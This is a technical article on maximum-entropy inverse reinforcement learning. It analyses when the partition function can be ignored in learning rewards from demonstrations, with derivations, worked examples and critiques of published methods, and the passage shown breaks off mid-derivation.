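# When the Partition Function Can Be Ignored in Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning

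## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the partition function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from recorded examples of their behaviour, called demonstrations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. The inverse task is to find a reward function that accounts for the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator may choose any course of behaviour, but that the probability of each one rises exponentially with its reward. Because probabilities must add up to one, the model divides by a normalising constant, the partition function. This constant changes with the reward function being tested and is often impractical to compute, so some methods leave it out.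 Whether they can do so safely depends on what the constant contributes to the inference.

People learn rewards from demonstrations mostly for practical reasons. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) notes that a teacher can often show a task more easily than program it. Hand-written rewards are also hard to get right, and a robot that optimises a flawed one may behave in ways nobody wanted (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Behaviour cloning skips the reward and trains a robot to copy the demonstrated actions directly, but small errors then take the robot into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy. A reward function is also usually a more compact description of behaviour, as Ng and Russell argued in 2000, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement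 Learning* (2026). They also had a scientific motive, which was that reward learning might serve in models of how people and animals learn.

### Trajectories, features and linear rewards

A trajectory ξ is a full sequence of states and actions, such as one taxi trip from pick-up to destination. Ξ is the set of all trajectories the demonstrator could have chosen. Each state s has a vector of measured properties, called its features φ(s), and the trajectory features Φ(ξ) are the sum of these vectors over the states in ξ. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers using a Φ(ξ) with 22 entries, which gave the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each type.

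The reward is linear in these features:

R(ξ, θ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

The only unknown is the vector θ, which holds one reward weight for each feature. If a driver hates hard left turns, the weight on that feature is large and negative. Doubling every weight does not change the ranking of trajectories, so θ has unit norm here unless stated otherwise. A separate parameter, introduced below, describes how strongly the demonstrator favors higher-ranked trajectories.

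Ziebart and colleagues point out that, even with linear rewards, many weight vectors make the same behaviour optimal, including the all-zero vector, under which every behaviour is optimal. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, so there may be no sensible θ under which their behaviour is exactly optimal.

### From matched features to exponential probabilities

The 2008 paper builds on an earlier idea of Abbeel and Ng, feature matching. Look for a probability distribution over trajectories whose expected features equal the average features of the demonstrations:

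Σ P(ξ) Φ(ξ) = Φ̄

where Φ̄ is the mean of Φ over the demonstrations. Because reward is linear, expected reward is θ times expected features. A distribution that matches the features therefore earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whichever θ the demonstrator has in mind.

Many distributions satisfy this condition, though, and some favour particular trajectories without support from the data. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among the distributions that match the features. They took the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), which is the most evenly spread distribution that the constraint allows.

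The exponential form follows in two lines. Attach a vector of multipliers λ to the feature constraint and a single multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero:

−log P(ξ) − 1 + λ·Φ(ξ) + μ = 0

so that P(ξ) = exp(λ·Φ(ξ)) · exp(μ − 1). The last factor is the same for every trajectory, and the sum-to-one requirement fixes its value. The multipliers λ play the part of reward weights, an interpretation that Gleave and Toyer (2022) spell out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Writing λ as βθ, with θ of length one, gives the model in the form used from here on:

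P(ξ | θ) = exp(βθ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = Σ exp(βθ·Φ(ξ′)), summed over every ξ′ in Ξ

Z(θ) is the partition function, and its sum becomes an integral in a continuous space. β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random among all trajectories, and at large β it almost always chooses one of the best. Ziebart and colleagues have no β because their θ may have any length. The separate β and most of the notation here come from Hoegerman and Losey's *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023).

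The partition function Z(θ) cancels when two trajectories are compared under the same weights θ. Their probability ratio is exp(β(R(ξ₁, θ) − R(ξ₂, θ))), so each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e^β. Inference instead compares how well two weight vectors explain the same observed trajectory, and that likelihood ratio contains Z(θ₂)/Z(θ₁), which is generally not one. Hoegerman and Losey describe the partition function as supplying a sense of scale. A high reward for the observed trajectory is weak evidence for θ if some alternative trajectory would have had a much higher reward under the same θ.

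The sum may count trajectories unequally by giving each a base weight. For example, *rePIRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards from the reasoning of language models, multiplies exp(reward) by a trajectory probability before integrating. The formula is exact only when actions have predictable results. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation that multiplies in the transition probabilities, but Gleave and Toyer show how it can go wrong. In their example, a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half. The approximate model treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can select with a penalty of log 2, so it can predict that a sensible agent takes the gamble. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, fixes this problem and is equivalent to the original when transitions are deterministic, as the rest of the discussion assumes.

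### Maximum likelihood and the gradient

One way to use the model is to pick the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For K demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_K, chosen independently, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = βθ·Σ Φ(ξᵢ) − K log Z(θ)

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) fit rewards with this expression, without the β, in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. The demonstrations appear only in the left-hand term. The right-hand term involves every trajectory in Ξ, including those the demonstrator did not take.

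To climb L(θ) one needs its gradient. The left-hand term contributes β Σ Φ(ξᵢ), a constant vector. For the other, differentiate the logarithm:

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ βΦ(ξ′) exp(βθ·Φ(ξ′)) = β Σ P(ξ′ | θ) Φ(ξ′)

The fraction exp(βθ·Φ(ξ′))/Z(θ) is the model's own probability for ξ′, so the result is β times the expected features under the current weights. Put together,

∇L(θ) = βK (Φ̄ − E_θ[Φ])

or, in words, demonstrated features minus the features expected under the current θ. If the demonstrator drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up, and once prediction and observation agree it stops moving. (With the length of θ held at one, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to θ has any effect.)

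The expected-features term comes entirely from log Z. Without log Z, the gradient is the constant vector βKΦ̄, which pushes θ in the same direction whatever its current value. The gradient no longer vanishes when the model fits the demonstrations, so only the fixed length of θ keeps the weights finite, and they end up pointing along the average demonstrated features. Dropping log Z also removes the feature matching from which Ziebart and colleagues derived the model, and therefore the guarantee that the learned behaviour earns the same reward as the demonstrator's.

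The log Z term also makes L(θ) concave when the length of θ is unconstrained, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. This is because the second derivative of log Z is β² times the covariance matrix of the features, which is never negative in any direction.

### The Bayesian posterior

A single best estimate hides how uncertain it is, which matters with three demonstrations more than with three thousand. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior P(θ) and computes a probability for every candidate. For independent demonstrations Hoegerman and Losey give

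P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξ_K) ∝ P(θ) · exp(βθ·Σ Φ(ξᵢ)) / Z(θ)^K

The likelihood of K demonstrations contains the partition function raised to the power K. Any error from leaving it out therefore compounds with each new demonstration, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

Bayes' theorem introduces another normalising constant, the overall probability of the data, which is easy to confuse with Z(θ). The probability of the data is an integral over all weight vectors, so it is the same for every θ and cancels when candidates are compared. Standard sampling algorithms move from one θ to another according to a ratio of posteriors, so they never need to compute this constant. However, the ratio still contains Z(θ) for both candidates. Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable. Hoegerman and Losey note that some robotics methods use sampling to avoid computing the probability of the data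 but do not account for Z(θ).

Some Bayesian methods normalise over single actions instead of whole trajectories. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability of an action depends exponentially on its long-run value, and the normalising constant is a sum over the actions available in that state. This sum is far shorter, but computing each long-run value still requires planning, and the model can assign different probabilities to trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their opening stretch. Normalising over trajectories gives each route a probability of one third, while normalising at each junction gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others.

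On the taxi data, which covered more than 100,000 miles by 25 drivers, the trajectory model predicted routes slightly better. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, against 77.3 per cent for the action-level model. The gap in average log probability was wider, at −6.85 against −7.91, so a typical real route was nearly three times as probable under the trajectory model. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because Ziebart and colleagues saved time by restricting Ξ to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, and a smaller Ξ leaves more probability for each path in it.

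### Why the partition function is costly

Z(θ) is a sum over every path the demonstrator could have taken, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. With four actions per step and fifty steps, there are 4⁵⁰ action sequences, about 10³⁰. Without a limit on length, the sum may not be finite. Suppose there are bⁿ paths of length n and every step has reward −c. The paths of length n then contribute bⁿ exp(−βcn), so the total diverges unless βc is greater than log b. Ziebart and colleagues warn that an infinite horizon can make Z diverge even when every state has negative reward.

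In small discrete problems with known dynamics, a recursion can compute Z without listing every path, because it shares work between paths that overlap. A later section covers this and other ways to compute or estimate Z. The recursion still has to visit every state and action at every time step. That is feasible for a road network of 300,000 segments, like the one in Pittsburgh, but a robot arm with seven joints, each divided into a hundred positions, has 10¹⁴ configurations, even without counting velocities or nearby objects.

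In a continuous space, the sum becomes an integral over whole paths, which has no closed form except in special cases. The reward is linear in Φ, but Φ is usually a complicated function of the path, involving distances to obstacles or the tilt of a cup, so the exponential of the reward can't be integrated by hand. Language models are discrete, but *rePIRL* calls the exact computation intractable for them too, because of their large action space and almost infinite state space.

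Z must also be recomputed at every gradient step and for every candidate reward in a sampling run, because it depends on θ. Gleave and Toyer show that log Z(θ) equals the best score an agent could reach from the starting state if it collected both reward and a bonus for randomness. Each computation of Z therefore means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

### A worked example

Three trajectories and two candidate weight vectors are enough to show what the constant does. Let the trajectories have features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 3). The demonstrator cares either about the first feature, θ = (1, 0), or about the second, θ = (0, 1); both are equally likely beforehand, and β = 1. The model then gives these values:

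| Trajectory | exp(reward), θ = (1, 0) | Probability | exp(reward), θ = (0, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 2.718 | 0.576 | 1 | 0.042 |
| B = (0, 1) | 1 | 0.212 | 2.718 | 0.114 |
| C = (0, 3) | 1 | 0.212 | 20.086 | 0.844 |
| Z(θ) | 4.718 | | 23.804 | |

The demonstrator picks B. This counts against (0, 1), even though B scores on the second feature and has none of the first. Someone who valued the second feature would probably have picked C, which offers three times as much of it, and would pick B only 11 per cent of the time. Someone who valued the first feature should have picked A, but would pick B by mistake 21 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of (0, 1) is 0.114/(0.114 + 0.212), about 0.35.

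Without Z, only the numerators for B remain, 2.718 against 1, so the probability of (0, 1) is 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, which reverses the conclusion. The two partition functions differ by a factor of five entirely because of C, since A and B together add 3.718 to each. If the demonstrator picks B three times in a row, the two answers move further apart, to 0.14 with the partition function and 0.95 without it.

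The gradient shows the same reversal. At θ = (0, 1), the expected features are (0.04, 2.65) and the demonstrated features are (0, 1). If the length of θ is free to change, the gradient is therefore (−0.04, −1.65), and the weight on the second feature should fall. Without log Z, the gradient is (0, 1) and the weight rises.

Removing C from the options makes both partition functions equal to 3.718, and the correct probability of (0, 1) becomes 0.73. Ignoring Z gave this same probability when C was still available. That result would have been correct for a demonstrator who could not choose C.

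## What ignoring the partition function means

### Comparing trajectories and comparing weights

To ignore the partition function is to treat Z(θ) as the same number for every θ. The usual excuse is that normalising constants cancel. Z(θ) does cancel between two trajectories under one weight vector, as the previous section showed, but not between two weight vectors for one trajectory:

P(ξ | θ₁) / P(ξ | θ₂) = exp(β(θ₁ − θ₂)·Φ(ξ)) · Z(θ₂)/Z(θ₁)

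A route planner that already has a reward can ignore the partition function Z, because it only needs to rank trajectories. Learning a reward from demonstrations does require Z, because the learner must compare different weights on the same trajectories, and Z changes with the weights.

Preference learning sits between these cases and causes some confusion. Suppose a robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. If the person picks between them with the same exponential rule, then

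P(ξ₁ preferred | θ) = exp(βθ·Φ(ξ₁)) / (exp(βθ·Φ(ξ₁)) + exp(βθ·Φ(ξ₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The sum over all of Ξ cancels because only the ratio between the two trajectories' probabilities matters. The method still normalises, since the denominator depends on θ, but it sums two terms instead of 10³⁰. Without that denominator, the answer "ξ₁" would count as the same evidence whatever ξ₂ was. A demonstration is the same kind of choice, but made from all the trajectories in Ξ instead of two.

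The best-known cancellation of this sort is in direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. Training looks for a policy π that earns a high reward r without straying far from a reference model π_ref. As Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, set out, the reward for giving response y to prompt x can then be written in terms of the policy:

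r(x, y) = α log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + α log Z(x)

Here α is the strength of the penalty for straying, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is impossible to compute in practice. But a preference between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, and α log Z(x) appears in both, so it cancels. Çağatan and Akgün show that the same cancellation happens when a bonus for randomness replaces the penalty.

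The partition function cancels only when comparing two responses to the same prompt under the same reward function, so Z(θ) cannot simply be dropped when learning from demonstrations. With responses to different prompts, the difference log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂) would remain. The policy π is also already normalised, because a language model divides by a sum over its vocabulary each time it predicts a token, which takes little compute.

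### The constant that sampling does remove

The constant that does cancel in Bayesian sampling is the overall probability of the data, P(D), where D is the set of demonstrations. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the standard form of Markov chain sampling, holds a current θ, proposes a nearby θ′ and moves there with probability min(1, P(θ′ | D)/P(θ | D)). Once P(D) has dropped out, this ratio of posteriors is

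[P(θ′)/P(θ)] · exp(βK(θ′ − θ)·Φ̄) · (Z(θ)/Z(θ′))^K

People who assume that sampling handles the constants leave out the last factor. In the earlier three-trajectory example, the sampler should accept a move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) 54 per cent of the time, but without Z it always accepts.

Inconsistent terminology makes this mistake easier to make. Hoegerman and Losey call Z(θ) the "normalizing function" and use "partition function" for the overall probability of the data. The claim that sampling cancels the partition function is therefore true in their terminology, but sampling does not cancel Z(θ).

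### When the posterior stays the same

Hoegerman and Losey's Proposition 1 gives the condition under which leaving Z out costs nothing: Z must not depend on θ. They prove it for a single trajectory, and the argument for K of them is just as short. Suppose Z(θ) = c for every θ. The posterior is

P(θ | D) = [P(θ) exp(βKθ·Φ̄)/c^K] / ∫ [P(θ′) exp(βKθ′·Φ̄)/c^K] dθ′

The factor c^K comes out of the integral and cancels the c^K in the numerator. This leaves the same posterior as setting Z to 1.

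"Every θ" can mean every θ that the prior allows, since the others contribute nothing to either side. With trajectory C removed from the earlier example, Z is 3.718 at both candidate weight vectors but 4.056 at the direction halfway between them. Ignoring Z is therefore exact if the prior allows only those two candidates, but not if it covers the whole circle.

The converse holds as well. Write P₀(θ | D) for the posterior without Z. Dividing one posterior by the other gives

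P(θ | D) / P₀(θ | D) = C / Z(θ)^K

where C collects the two integrals and does not depend on θ. If the posteriors agree, the left-hand side is 1, so Z(θ)^K equals C for every θ that the prior allows, and Z is constant there. Agreement on one set of demonstrations is enough to force this. No lucky dataset exists for which a varying Z still gives exactly the right posterior.

Rearranging the same equation shows that ignoring Z under the prior P(θ) is equivalent to doing the inference correctly under a different prior, proportional to P(θ)·Z(θ)^K. That prior favours weights under which the demonstrator had many high-reward trajectories to choose from. Evidence eventually outweighs an ordinary bad prior, but the exponent K makes this one strengthen as fast as the evidence does. If Z(θ₁) is 10 per cent larger than Z(θ₂), the shortcut inflates the odds on θ₁ by a factor of 1.1 after one demonstration,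 2.6 after ten and nearly 14,000 after a hundred.

### The average-features estimate

Without log Z, the log-likelihood of K demonstrations reduces to βKθ·Φ̄. This expression is linear in θ, so it has no maximum unless something limits θ. The rationality coefficient β cannot be learned from the data for the same reason, since a larger β always increases the expression when θ·Φ̄ is positive.

With θ of length one, θ·Φ̄ equals ‖Φ̄‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is largest when they point the same way. The maximum is therefore

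θ̂ = Φ̄ / ‖Φ̄‖

This is the average-features estimate, the mean feature vector of the demonstrations scaled to length one. If Φ̄ is zero, every direction scores equally well. The choice of constraint also affects the answer far more than it should. If the absolute values of the weights had to add up to one instead, the maximum would put all the weight on the feature whose average had the largest absolute value, unless there was a tie.

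Computing a full posterior does not correct the error from ignoring Z. Under a uniform prior on the unit sphere, the density without Z is proportional to exp(βK‖Φ̄‖ θ·θ̂). This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, centred on θ̂ and equally wide in every direction. The correct posterior generally has a different width in each direction, because demonstrations provide more information about features that vary widely across the available trajectories than about features that barely vary. The density without Z does not depend on which other trajectories were available, so its width cannot reflect these differences.

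As demonstrations accumulate from someone with true weights θ*, Φ̄ converges to the expected features under θ*. The shortcut's posterior then concentrates on weights that point in the direction of those expected features, which is correct only if θ* points in the same direction.

The average-features estimate and the full model's estimate often have different directions, because the direction of a feature vector depends on where the features are measured from. Adding the same vector c to the features of every trajectory doesn't change the full model, since exp(βθ·Φ(ξ)) and Z(θ) both gain the factor exp(βθ·c). But it changes the direction of the average-features estimate from that of Φ̄ to that of Φ̄ + c, which can be any direction, depending on c.

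Hoegerman and Losey use an example in which ignoring the partition function Z gives a badly wrong answer, though they do not analyse it in these terms. A robot learns at what angle s to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The two features are −5(s + 1) and −(π/2 − s), so someone with weights (1, 0) wants the cup horizontal and someone with weights (0, 1) wants it vertical. Both weightings are equally likely beforehand. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontal and β = 1, the correct probability of (1, 0) is 0.95, but leaving out Z gives 0.03.

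The reason is that rewards under (1, 0) are at most −5, while rewards under (0, 1) are at least −1.57. Whatever the person does, the robot concludes that they want the cup vertical, and a larger β makes the robot more certain. Rewriting the first feature as −5s shifts it by a constant and leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. The correct probability is still 0.95, but the shortcut's answer rises from 0.03 to 0.83.

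### Why neural rewards collapse

Replacing θ·Φ(ξ) with a neural network removes the little protection the shortcut had. Without log Z, training maximises the sum of the network's reward R_w(ξ) over the demonstrations, where w is the network's parameters. The easiest way to do this is to raise the output for every input. Adding an increasingly large constant to the output improves the objective without limit but doesn't distinguish better behaviour from worse. Capping the output doesn't help much, because a network can still achieve the best possible score by giving everything the maximum reward, including both spilling the coffee and pouring it.

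With log Z in the objective, adding a constant to the reward does not change the objective, because log Z rises by as much as the reward of each demonstration. The gradient again subtracts the model's prediction from the demonstrator's behaviour, with ∇R_w in place of the features. Subtracting the prediction lowers the reward of behaviour that the demonstrator could have chosen but did not.

A linear reward with a weight vector of fixed length can't collapse completely, because raising the reward at Φ lowers it at −Φ. But this protects the inference only if some available trajectories have features near −Φ. In the cup example, both features are negative or zero for every trajectory, so no trajectory has features −Φ unless Φ is zero.

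### Three standards of harmlessness

Whether ignoring the partition function does harm depends on what the inference is for. The strictest standard is that it should give the same posterior as the full model. Proposition 1 and its converse show that this happens exactly when Z is constant over the weights that the prior allows. A robot that asks for help when it is unsure needs this standard, or something close to it, because it acts on the spread of the posterior as well as the centre.

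Under a looser standard, Z can be ignored as long as the best estimate stays the same. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses (2, 0) from four trajectories with features (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average-features estimate is (1, 0). The full model gives the same estimate, even though Z varies from 9.52 at (1, 0) to 5.09 at (0, 1). But ignoring Z overstates the confidence in that estimate, making (1, 0) 7.4 times as likely as (0, 1) when the correct figure is 3.9.

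The loosest standard requires only that a trajectory that is best under the shortcut's estimate also be best under the correct one. Among those four trajectories, (2, 0) is the best for any weight vector within 63 degrees of (1, 0), so an estimate that was 60 degrees out would still produce the right behaviour. But if the robot later has to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the boundary is at 45 degrees and the same error leads to the wrong choice. People usually learn a reward, and not just a policy, because they want to use it in new situations, so meeting this standard in the training environment is weak reassurance.

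Hoegerman and Losey measure something close to each of these. For the cup, they report the error in the robot's belief. In their simulations, they report the distance between the true and estimated θ, and in their user study they also report the regret, which is the reward lost by following the learned trajectory instead of the ideal one. But the simulation and user-study measures compare the estimate with the truth, and even a correct inference from three demonstrations may be some way from the truth.

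### Constants in the published methods

In their approximation for random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues assume that a partition function is constant, which a hurried reader could mistake for permission to drop it. Let o be one outcome of all the random transitions, specifying the next state for every action. Once o is fixed, the world is deterministic and has its own partition function Z(θ, o). The probability of a trajectory is then an average of exp(reward)/Z(θ, o) over all the outcomes compatible with it, which is generally intractable to compute. Ziebart and colleagues assume that Z(θ, o) is the same for every o, so it can be factored out of the average. The probabilities of the compatible outcomes then sum to the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory.

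The argument holds θ fixed. It assumes that Z is constant across different random outcomes, which doesn't imply that Z is constant across different rewards. The resulting formula still has a partition function that depends on θ, and the paper's algorithm computes it.

The assumption turns out to be unnecessary. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula without it. They start from q(ξ), the probability of the starting state multiplied by the transition probabilities, which serves as a base weight for each trajectory. Among all distributions p that match the demonstrated features, they choose the one closest to q, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(ξ)(log p(ξ) − log q(ξ)). The Lagrange-multiplier argument then runs almost exactly as it does for maximum entropy, and gives

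P(ξ | θ) = q(ξ) exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

They repair only the derivation, so the formula is the same and −log Z(θ) stays in their log-likelihood. The model therefore still treats lucky outcomes as something an agent can select, which was Gleave and Toyer's objection.

A more recent paper does leave the constant out, but in a place where this is legitimate. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to know which of many candidate features belong in the reward. They estimate how probable each demonstrated trajectory is from the density of the states it visits, and then test how well each feature predicts the logarithm of that probability. In the formula log P(ξ | θ) = θ·Φ(ξ) − log Z(θ), they omit the last term as constant. All the trajectories come from one demonstrator with one θ, so log Z(θ) shifts every log-probability by the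 same amount and has no effect on a correlation. (Multiplying the densities of single states as if they were independent is a much bolder step.)

Baimukashev and colleagues then learn the weights by training a policy on the current reward, collecting trajectories from it and subtracting the features of those trajectories from the demonstrated ones. This restores the contrast that log Z provides. Fitting θ to the paper's shortened formula alone would give the average-features estimate.

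*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which introduced the method, is harder to defend. It uses an action-level model in which action a in state s has probability exp(αQ*(s, a, R))/Zᵢ, where R is the reward function, Q* is the action's long-run value if all later choices are optimal, and α plays the role of β. Zᵢ is a sum over actions and depends on R, but when Ramachandran and Amir multiply over all the observed actions, they write the combined normaliser as a single constant Z. After applying Bayes' theorem, they merge Z with the probability of the data into another constant, Z′. They observe that Z′ is hard to compute, but that sampling needs only ratios, "so this is not a problem".

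This holds for the probability of the data but not for the Zᵢ. Ramachandran and Amir drop the normalising constant in their proof that the sampler converges quickly, and work with α ΣQ* alone. That expression has the same defect as a neural reward without Z. Q* can be at most Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward a state may have and γ is the discount factor. A reward function that gives Rmax to every state reaches this limit everywhere, so it is a peak of the simplified posterior whatever the expert did. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior mean instead of the peak, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

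Putting the Zᵢ back would take very little extra computation. The algorithm already computes the value of every action in every state each time it considers a new reward function, so each Zᵢ is one more short sum. The convergence result would still hold, with larger constants, because log Zᵢ varies across reward functions no more than the αQ* terms that the proof already bounds.

Hoegerman and Losey list three works that may not account for the normaliser, and later cite all three as the source of the "Ignore" method in their experiments. Only one clearly fits that description. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the action-level model and does include the normaliser, as the full sum over actions in the denominator of its likelihood. Its use of sampling to avoid computing the probability of the data is sound.

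*Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, by Cui and Niekum, is a more mixed case. Its background section repeats Ramachandran and Amir's step of merging the constants. But its own method also learns from actions that a person has marked as bad, and the probability of a bad label is 1 − exp(αQ)/Zᵢ. Without Zᵢ, that number could easily be negative. The likelihood for labelled actions includes Zᵢ, and the algorithm computes the sum over actions explicitly when it estimates how informative a question would be.

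In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) do leave out Z(θ). Their algorithm, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form an initial belief about the weights, then refines it by asking the person to choose between trajectories. They write that P(ξ | θ) is proportional to exp(βθ·Φ(ξ)), which is true when θ is fixed and ξ varies. In the next formula, they substitute this expression into Bayes' theorem, where ξ is fixed and θ varies, so the omitted factor 1/Z(θ) is no longer constant. The initial belief becomes exp(βθ·ΣΦ(ξᵢ)) times the prior, with the length of θ at most one. Under a uniform prior, it peaks at the average-features estimate.

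*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier version of the algorithm. It leaves Z out for demonstrations and, within a page, writes out the two-term denominator for preferences.

Because the algorithm collects demonstrations before asking questions, the error in the log-odds between two weight vectors stays fixed at K(log Z(θ₁) − log Z(θ₂)) once the demonstrations are in. Each answer then adds evidence with its own normaliser, so enough informative answers will outweigh the error. This requires extra questions, though, and the method is meant to ask fewer. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof treats the initial belief as the correct posterior after the demonstrations, so it covers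 the algorithm as printed only where Z is constant.

In simulations, Palan and colleagues found that DemPref learned more efficiently than a standard method based on preferences alone. The demonstrations evidently helped, even without the partition function. But DemPref also reuses the demonstrations when it generates questions, and the comparison didn't include a version with the partition function, so the result can't show how much omitting it hurt performance.

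## When the partition function is exactly constant

Ignoring the partition function leaves the posterior unchanged when Z(θ) is the same for every θ that the prior allows. This is hard to check directly because Z is hard to compute, so a designer needs a condition on the trajectories themselves. In their Proposition 2, Hoegerman and Losey propose that the feature vectors must form a sphere. This condition is close to correct, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

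### Proposition 2 and its proof

Proposition 2 assumes linear rewards and lets θ be any vector of length one. It states that Z does not depend on θ if and only if the set of feature vectors is a sphere centred at zero:

Φ(Ξ) = {v : ‖v‖ = σ}, for some radius σ ≥ 0

With two features, the sphere is a circle. With σ = 0, every trajectory has zero reward and Z is trivially constant.

In a short proof, Hoegerman and Losey argue that for any two unit vectors θ₁ and θ₂, Z(θ₁) and Z(θ₂) can be equal only if every trajectory ξ has a partner ξ′ with θ₁·Φ(ξ) = θ₂·Φ(ξ′). This means that every reward available under one weight vector must also be available under the other. They then say that only a sphere allows this for all pairs of weight vectors.

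The first step has a gap, because two sums can be equal without having any terms in common. Suppose there is a single feature, so that the only unit weights are +1 and −1, and four trajectories with features 2, −1, −1 and −1. The possible rewards are 2 and −1 under θ = +1, and −2 and 1 under θ = −1, so no trajectory has a partner. But if e^β = 2.618, which means that β is about 0.96, then

Z(+1) = e^(2β) + 3e^(−β) = 6.854 + 1.146 = 8

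Z(−1) = e^(−2β) + 3e^β = 0.146 + 7.854 = 8

The two values of Z happen to be equal at that β, but at β = 2 they are 55.0 and 22.2. Hoegerman and Losey allow β to be any non-negative number. If Z has to be constant at every such β, the rewards do have to match, so the first step can be repaired.

The second step does not hold. Suppose the feature vectors fill a whole disc of radius σ, instead of only its edge. In every direction, the rewards then take every value from −σ to σ, so every trajectory has its partner even though the feature vectors do not form a circle. The partner condition also concerns only whether a reward is available at all, while Z is a sum over trajectories and so depends on how many of them earn each reward.

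### Why a sphere is not enough

The feature distribution describes how the available trajectories are spread over feature space, with each trajectory counted at its base weight. If N is the total base weight and E₀ is the average over this distribution, then

Z(θ) = N · E₀[exp(βθ·Φ)]

N is the same for every θ, so Z is constant exactly when this average is.

Imagine a walker who always finishes one kilometre from the starting point, in any direction. The two features are the distances travelled east and north. The feature vectors form a full circle centred at zero, as Proposition 2 requires. But suppose that more routes lead east than west, with a density proportional to 1 + ½cos t at an angle t from east, so that three times as many routes end due east as due west. For a walker whose weights point at an angle α from east, the average is

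E₀[exp(βθ·Φ)] = I₀(β) + ½I₁(β) cos α

I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which any numerical library can compute. At β = 1, the average is 1.55 for someone who wants to go east and 0.98 for someone who wants to go west. Ignoring Z multiplies the odds of east over west by 1.57 after one demonstration and by about 94 after ten.

The best estimate is also wrong. If the walker wants to go north, with θ = (0, 1) and β = 1, the expected features are proportional to (½, 1), so the average-features estimate converges to a direction 26.6 degrees east of north. The walker drifts east only because more routes go there, but under the shortcut this drift counts as a preference.

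Some researchers think that a model of human choice shouldn't count routes in this way. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on models of human decisions, proposes making a trajectory less likely the more its features resemble those of other trajectories. Its model reduces to the ordinary exponential model for a finite sample in which every trajectory has its own feature vector. With a narrow enough measure of resemblance, this weighting would cancel the crowding in the east and make the circle nearly uniform. The "if" half of Proposition 2 would then be close to true.

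In a continuous space, the count also depends on how the designer measures the space of trajectories. Equal steps in a robot's joint angles do not move its hand by equal distances, so the same set of motions can have one feature distribution when measured by joint angle and another when measured by hand position. A similar choice comes up with word vectors. Their partition function is the sum of exp(w·c) over the vocabulary, where w is a word's vector and c is the context's vector. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) treats the sum that counts every word once and the sum that weights words by frequency as separate partition functions, each with its own conditions for being constant.

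Equal feature norms don't guarantee a constant Z, because the feature vectors may cover only part of the sphere. For example, the trajectories (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have norm one, but at β = 1, Z is 3.72 at θ = (1, 0), 4.06 at (1, 1)/√2 and 0.99 at (−1, −1)/√2. A person with weights (1, 1)/√2 likes both features equally, and a person with weights (−1, −1)/√2 dislikes both equally. Both people would choose each trajectory with probability 1/2, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. If Z is ignored, however, each demonstration multiplies the odds that the person likes both features rather than dislikes both by 4.1, and ten demonstrations multiply them by about 1.4 million.

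### Why a sphere is not necessary

Constant Z does not require equal norms either. Suppose that each feature follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², independently of the others. This is a centred Gaussian with equal variances. The reward θ·Φ is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables. It has mean zero and variance s²(θ₁² + … + θ_d²), where θ₁ to θ_d are the individual weights. Because θ has length one, the variance is s² in every direction. The average of exp(βx) over such a variable x follows from completing the square:

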